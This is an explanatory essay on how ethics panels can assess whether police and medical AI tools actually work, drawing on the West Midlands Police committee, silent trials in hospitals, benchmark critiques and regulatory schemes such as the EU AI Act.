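A panel's approval deserves trust only if its members can tell a working tool from a useless one. Some members of US boards have told interviewers that they do not feel qualified to judge clinical trials. Few people have all the skills needed to review AI systems, but the members of a small panel can cover them together.

### Five questions and the skills they need

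| Question | Skill | An answer that should prompt more questions |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recorded outcome stand for the one that matters? | Knowledge of the subject | "We predict charges because we have good records of them." |
| Did the developers test the model on later records that it had not seen, with no leakage? | Machine learning | "We held back a random fifth of the records." |
| How uncertain are the figures, and what is the base rate? | Statistics | "It is 97.8% accurate." |
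| Does it beat the comparator? | Evaluation design | "It is twenty times better than chance." |
| How will staff use it? | Knowledge of the work | "That will be up to individual officers." |

Knowing about crime helps reviewers more than knowing about computing when they judge whether a record is a good stand-in for what it is meant to measure. In July 2020 the West Midlands force's analysts proposed a model to map "county lines" gangs, which exploit people to deal drugs along transport routes. According to the minutes of the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee, one member feared that the police under-recorded female victims and vulnerable adults, so the model might direct officers towards male victims. Someone who knows how the gangs work can raise that problem without seeing any code.

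Statistical skill matters most when a test is small. If the violence tool flagged 50 people in a trial and was right about 10 of them, its precision would be 20%, the same as in the full example. But with so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. If a force then visited 2,000 flagged people, the tool might be right about as few as 180 of them or as many as 620.

Somebody has to plan the evaluation before a tool goes live. The committee advised approving the model for finding modern slavery, but it wanted the force to compare the results with its previous way of finding cases. For that comparison, the force needs to know whom officers would have picked without the tool, and it can no longer find that out once they have seen the tool's suggestions.

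Knowledge of the work includes knowing how staff use the software's scores. Since 2019, the committee had been reviewing the model that forecasts which offenders will move on to more harmful crimes. Oswald and colleagues report that an internal evaluation in 2022 suggested that the staff who manage offenders did not use it much, although it may have helped with borderline cases. A test of accuracy would not have revealed this. Staff can also rely on a tool too much. When the force proposed to forecast incidents involving mental illness, a committee member asked whether officers would arrive expecting one, and so be more ready to detain people under the Mental Health Act.

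### An example of leakage

Data leakage is the hardest of these problems to see from outside, because it makes a model look better. In another invented version of the violence tool, analysts test in early 2025 whether it could have predicted who would commit serious violence in 2023 and 2024. They use only crimes and intelligence reports from before 2023, but they also include a warning marker that officers put on a person's file after a violent arrest. Some of those markers could have been added because of the same violence the tool is meant to predict.

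The database stores the marker without a date, so many of the people who turned violent in 2023 or 2024 have it by early 2025. Officers added it because of the violence the tool is meant to predict. The model therefore treats the marker as a strong sign of future violence. In the test, it flags 2,000 people and is right about 900, a precision of 45%.

Once the force starts using the tool, the tool loses its best predictor, because people who have not yet been violent do not have the marker. It is right about only 400 of the 2,000 people it flags.

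Testing on later records would not have exposed the mistake. The analysts took the training and test records from the same copy of the database, so both contained markers added after the day of the forecast. They needed to rebuild every input as it stood on that day, or leave out inputs they could not date.

A reviewer who cannot read code can still ask whether an officer could have looked up each input on the morning of the forecast, and which inputs matter most to the model. It is suspicious if nearly all of the model's accuracy comes from a single input. Another common form of leakage occurs when the same person appears in both the training and the test records, perhaps under two spellings of a name. The model may then match the person to an earlier record instead of predicting anything. Holding back a random fifth of the records is therefore a weak test, particularly if the developers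 split the records by event and not by person.

### Skill without access

A panel of excellent statisticians could not have found that marker in a ten-page summary. In the West Midlands, too, the people who found the coding error in the violence model had the code.

Panels may not even get a proper description of the data. In April 2019 the West Midlands committee asked about a technique the analysts used to turn free-text police records into inputs for the offender model. The analysts replied with a list of the inputs, thirteen of which had names such as "topic1_max_value". A specialist could have guessed that these inputs measured how strongly a record matched some theme, but would have had to look at the records to tell what the theme was or whether it made sense as a predictor of crime.

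Police forces have good reasons not to hand people's files to a group of volunteers. The researchers who studied the committee in 2024 did not try to observe systems running on live data, because they could not have got security clearance within their six-month project. Instead, a panel can ask the force's analysts to run a check. The committee asked whether the offender model's inputs could indirectly reveal someone's ethnicity, and the analysts tested this and reported that the inputs could not. That is much better than a verbal assurance, but members still depended on the analysts to do the test properly.

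The problem is worse if a supplier treats its software as a trade secret. The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) requires federal agencies that cannot see an AI system's code or data to test it in other ways, such as putting queries to it and studying the answers, or giving the supplier test data and collecting the results. The second method works best if the agency does not give the supplier the correct answers.

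AI coding assistants can now search the code that prepares data for mistakes like the undated marker, which makes the machine-learning skill easier to get. This only works if the force or its supplier shares the code.

A panel has more trouble getting results from live use than test results, because it has usually finished with a project by the time the tool is in use. One West Midlands member told the researchers that the committee never really went back to see how the force had used a tool it had signed off, or whether the tool had picked out the wrong people. Another thought there was a tiny chance that projects were going ahead without anyone telling the committee. Oswald and colleagues recommend agreeing, for each project, on what would bring a live tool back to the committee, and keeping a bank of past cases so that members can learn from how earlier projects turned out.

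### What the West Midlands committee changed

The committee recruited people with the skills it lacked. On 8 July 2020, a week after it voted to reject the violence model, it was due to interview candidates for a new member specialising in data analytics. It has since gained statisticians, data scientists, geographers and economists. One member recalled that in 2019 and 2020 the force's analysts had tried, without much success, to explain the statistics to people without the background.

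The same member said that, with specialists in the room, they no longer needed to understand some of the technical material. This is efficient, but it fails when the specialists are absent or miss something. Recruitment of specialists had already begun when the committee let the fall in the offender model's precision pass, apparently without comment. So even with specialists, somebody still needs to compare each new set of figures with the last.

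Training could make the other members less dependent. The UK's Health Research Authority expects members of research ethics committees to do five hours of training a year, which would be plenty to learn how to read a table of how many people a system flagged and missed. But West Midlands members had been offered only a couple of sessions over several years.

In July 2020 the committee also told the force that papers should address the committee's previous advice, explain the statistics so that a lay member could follow them, and always describe what officers would do with the results. At the same meeting, one member wanted more technical detail about the stabbing forecasts, including which data went into them and how well they predicted, but thought the meeting was the wrong place to discuss it. Both requests are reasonable, and a plain summary with a technical annex would meet them. Oswald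 and colleagues suggest setting aside separate time for technical discussion.

The most useful change was the standard statement of plain counts that the committee requested for the slavery model. In the wording that the National Data Analytics Solution's *Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020) repeats, the statement for the invented violence tool would read:

- Out of a population of 100,000 people, we would expect to identify 2,000 as likely to commit serious violence.
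- Of those people, 1,600 will have been falsely identified.
- There will be 600 people who go on to commit serious violence whom the model will not identify.

Anyone can see from this that the tool is wrong about most of the people it flags. The team promised to put the statement on the home page of the slavery tool, where officers as well as the committee would see it.

The statement omits the comparator, the uncertainty in the figures, the date of the test and how the force found out who was violent. It would also make the model with the undated marker look excellent, because a statement can only be as good as the test behind it. A fourth line could give the comparator, which is the most important omission: "Officers choosing 2,000 people without the tool would find about so many."

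### What lay members add

Lay members are unlikely to find leakage, but they may be the best people on a panel to judge how much harm an error does. A data scientist can set out the options for a cutoff but has no special authority to choose between them. Someone whose family has had a police visit at home will know about harms from the visit that do not appear in a table of results.

They also notice assumptions that specialists have stopped seeing. One model described people exploited by gangs as the "workforce" of a drugs network. A committee member objected, and the police officer presenting the model agreed it was a fair point. Staff who think of exploited people as a gang's workforce may be slower to treat them as victims.

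People outside a field can be useful even on scientific questions. In *A CTSA One Health Alliance guidance on institutional review*, Moore, O'Kell and colleagues (2021) advise US veterinary schools on reviewing studies of people's pets. They set out the argument that experts may overestimate a study's likely benefit because they are attached to their field. They add that ethics committees have sometimes spotted substantial methodological flaws that the investigators had missed. The evidence is a few notable cases, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

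Community representatives on the West Midlands committee worried that knowing little about AI would sideline them. Oswald and colleagues' other interviewees did not share this worry, and valued the representatives for their experience rather than technical knowledge. The committee has still struggled to recruit a more diverse membership, and a single representative cannot speak for a whole community, as some interviewees pointed out.

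### Silent trials and staged evaluation

Hospitals use silent trials to test AI tools without depending on anyone to spot flaws on paper. In these trials, the software runs on patients' data as they arrive, and the clinical team cannot see its predictions.

*A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pathway with three stages. Researchers first develop a model from existing data, then run it in a silent trial, and only then test it where it can influence care. Each stage has its own ethical justification. Studying old records puts patients at little risk beyond the loss of privacy, so it needs less evidence than letting the model affect their treatment.

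Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, followed these stages at a children's hospital in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict which of them would need surgery for a blockage. Most of these infants get better without treatment, but doctors often monitor them for years and may use invasive tests. The model scored 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images, using the same scale as for Epic's sepsis tool, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

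In the silent trial, from August to December 2020, the score fell to 0.50. At the chosen cutoff the model flagged every kidney as blocked. The team suspected that the new patients were different, because they were younger and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51.

The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the score rose to 0.85. A panel that had read about the first test would have had no reason to ask about file formats, and the team's own experts did not guess the cause straight away.

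Because the team had used the first silent trial to repair the model, that trial was no longer an independent test. Kwong and colleagues therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new scans, where it scored 0.91. It correctly identified 97% of the 75 scans that showed blocked kidneys and 54% of the 636 that did not. Despite the high score, only about 73 of the roughly 366 scans it would have flagged, or 20%, showed blocked kidneys. But it would also have cleared about 343 scans correctly and missed only two blocked kidneys, so it could be more useful for sparing children tests than for choosing whom to operate on.

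The team also checked that the model worked for different groups and concluded that the results supported its safety. The model found 100% of the blocked kidneys in girls, but the second trial had only six such scans. A model that catches 60% of these cases would get all six right about one time in twenty. A panel should ask how many cases each reassuring percentage is based on.

Other teams' silent trials vary a great deal. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as precision and recall. Far fewer reported checking the software's outputs against the actual conditions of patients in that clinic, and the studies paid less attention to how staff would use the software. The review covers only published studies, and hospitals may run many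 more silent trials that they never write up.

There are still no formal guidelines for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project to write some, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that these trials should become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a later review, found little direct evidence about how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire the tools they already use.

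A police force could run a silent trial by storing the violence tool's list where officers cannot see it, fixing the software version and cutoff, and waiting. It would also need to record whom officers chose to visit during the trial, for comparison. Unlike a kidney scan, though, the tool predicts what will happen over the next two years. *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with the one of interest. For the violence tool, this might be arrests for assault within three months. An early result could show that a tool is broken, as the first silent trial did in Toronto, but would be weaker evidence that it works.

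Some officers may feel uncomfortable about locking away a list of people who might be about to hurt someone. But nobody knows before the trial whether the list is any good, and officers can still act on everything they already know. If the tool later proves valuable, the delay will have done real harm, so the force should make the trial no longer than necessary.

The third stage, ideally a randomised trial, is needed to find out whether acting on the predictions helps anyone. *AI as an intervention* notes that such trials are expensive.

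### When the tool can do almost anything

These methods assume that a tool does one job. A general-purpose model can summarise a witness statement, translate an interview or draft a letter, and no single figure measures how well it does all of them. Reviewers have to judge the particular use as well as the model.

Scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks, are the usual evidence that a general-purpose model is good. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts and found that many had weaknesses that undermined the claims based on them. For example, some set out to measure something like "reasoning" without defining it. Test scores can therefore have the same construct validity problem as arrest records. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Benchmarks can also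 leak into training data, so a model may have already been trained on the questions and answers.

A high score can also be sound without predicting how well people do when they use the model. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do. Three language models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models identified one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Newer models are much more capable than these, which date from 2024, so the gap may now be smaller, but testing a model alone still could not detect it.

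McCradden, Joshi and colleagues argue in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* for treating a medical AI tool as one part of a set of practices that together may benefit patients. On this view, reviewers would approve the whole arrangement, including the software, the staff and the checks they make.

Suppose the force wants an AI assistant to summarise the file of each person on the violence list, so that officers can read a page before a visit. A panel could ask experienced officers to compare 100 summaries with the original files and count how many contain something false or leave out something important. If they find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be 60 of the 2,000 summaries. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether officers would notice the errors before the visit, and on how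 many mistakes they make when they read the files themselves in a hurry.

The result would apply only to those summaries. If staff began asking the same assistant which of the 2,000 people was most dangerous, the panel would have no evidence about its answers. Suppliers update their models often, so the force would need to repeat the check after a major update. It could do this with little extra work by reusing the same 100 files and the officers' notes on them, provided it does not share them with the supplier.

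### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Examples | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel judges everything | West Midlands panel; Microsoft's internal standard | Specialist members and longer meetings | The panel may judge validity badly |
| Someone verifies that a competent review took place | UK research ethics committees; Canadian and US rules for government AI | An expert reviewer for each system | The organisation often chooses the reviewer |
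| Two separate approvals | Scientific review committees and IRBs; plans for PoliceAI | Two sets of papers and two waits | Some questions may fall between the two bodies |
| A regulator or outside auditor tests the tool | Medical devices; parts of the EU AI Act | Fees, paperwork and delay | A general test may not apply locally |

When one panel judges everything, the same people see both a system's error rate and the plan for using the system. CIOMS similarly wants committees to be able to consider science and ethics together. The West Midlands panel costs little because its members are unpaid, but it meets only about four times a year and depends on a few specialists.

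A company can also put validity and ethics into one process. The 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires the company's systems to be "fit for purpose", meaning that they "provide valid solutions for the problems they are designed to solve". Product teams must explain how a system will solve the problem for each intended use, and act if evidence later shows that it does not. The standard also covers fairness, privacy and human oversight.

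The rule seems to have had some effect. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces, partly because scientists do not agree on what emotions are or how faces show them. An ethics panel could have asked whether the EU's lie detector had a similar problem. But Microsoft's staff apply the standard to Microsoft's products, and outsiders rarely see the assessments, so an external panel would have to ask for them.

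### Verifying someone else's review

A panel that verifies a review needs less expertise, because it judges the reviewer rather than the model. For veterinary studies, Moore and colleagues recommend that the board ask whether a protocol has already had a scientific review, and look harder at the science if it has not had a rigorous one. Even then, the board's own check is basic, covering matters such as whether the researchers have justified the number of animals.

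Canada has applied the idea to AI in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers systems that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether to grant someone a benefit. Departments score each system's likely impact from one to four. If a system scores two or higher, they must have qualified outside experts review it, and must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. The reviewers may be academics, researchers from a non-governmental organisation, experts from another part of government or a specialist contractor. Departments can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

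Publishing the review lets outsiders judge how thorough it was, which they could not do with the EU's reports on iBorderCtrl. But the department still chooses the reviewer and often pays them, and a reviewer who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Specifications published in a journal may also give little information about how a system performs on real applications.

In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 makes someone inside the agency responsible for checking validity. Before using AI that greatly affects people's rights or safety, the agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use and assess its impact, including whether the data are suitable. A reviewer who did not work on the system must examine the assessment, and an official must accept the remaining risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system, but their chief AI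 officers can waive them in particular cases. An internal reviewer costs less than an outside expert and can see confidential data, but may find it hard to tell senior colleagues that their project does not work. The memorandum does not govern city or state police forces.

An earlier review also gives a panel little assurance unless the panel knows what the reviewer looked at. *A maturity model for the scientific review of clinical trial designs* cites a study of the peer review that funders use to choose projects. Reviewers could comment on dozens of topics, and only 2% of their comments concerned the research design, with another 9% on the methods. The paper's authors run or advise on a programme of separate design reviews, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the figures support the view that a panel should ask to see the review and check that it answers the questions about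 leakage, uncertainty and the comparator.

### Two approvals

With two separate approvals, specialists can test the tool while a different body considers whether anyone should use it. Some US institutions already divide the review of trials this way, and PoliceAI would do something similar for UK forces. It could test a widely used product once for dozens of forces, which is far cheaper than asking each local panel to find a data scientist.

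Using a separate body to test validity means a second set of papers and a second wait. Each body may also assume that the other has settled the hardest question. Testers can establish that the violence tool's precision is 20%, but not whether that is good enough for a home visit. A panel that receives a certificate marked "validated" may not realise that it still has to make that decision. The testers should therefore report the figures and their limits, not just a pass or fail.

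The division works less well for tools that forces build themselves. These change often and may run in only one place, so a national centre has less reason to prioritise them. An ethics panel may also reject a project on principle after testers have spent months on it, so there is a case for asking the panel about a tool's purpose before testing starts.

### Regulators and auditors

The EU's AI Act appears to offer the strongest outside check. It requires high-risk systems, which include many police tools for assessing individuals, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The Act also sets standards for the data used in training and testing.

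These duties are not yet in force for such systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028, and the Act will take full effect that year, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought the EU more time.

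When the duties do apply, regulators will not test most of these tools. For high-risk uses other than biometrics, the provider normally assesses its own system and declares that it complies, though national authorities can investigate later. A police force that builds a risk score for its own use would therefore mostly be checking its own work. The Act also doesn't define what level of accuracy is "appropriate", or require a system to do better than the method it replaces. A force could honestly report a precision of 20% where the Act requires it, and still not learn whether its officers could have found the same people without the tool.

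*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission has estimated the cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems. That is a serious expense for a small supplier, but it is modest beside the cost of acting on a list of 2,000 people, since even the higher figure is about €20 per visit. However, most of the money would pay for documentation and management systems, and an independent test of the model would cost extra.

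Medical devices need outside approval more often, but the evidence that they work is not always published. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 36 AI products for analysing images of the eye that were on sale in Europe, Australia and America. Seven had no published, peer-reviewed evidence that they worked, and another eight had only one study. Of the 131 studies found, 38% were independent of the manufacturer and only 8% compared two or more products directly. Regulators may have seen unpublished tests, so the missing studies do not prove that the products are poor. But a hospital choosing between products, or an ethics panel checking a supplier's claims, cannot use tests that only the regulator has seen.

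Private auditors can be quicker, and a force could require an audit in its contract with a supplier. If the supplier pays the auditor and sets the questions, the audit may be as narrow as the audits of hiring software that Raji and colleagues criticised. The force could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself and supplying local data for the test.

Local data matter even when the outside tester is excellent. A change of file format was enough to make the Toronto model fail in the hospital that developed it. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that medical AI should be evaluated where it will be used, whatever tests it has passed elsewhere. A police force that buys an approved tool would likewise need to test it on its own records, with its own officers, before relying on the approval.
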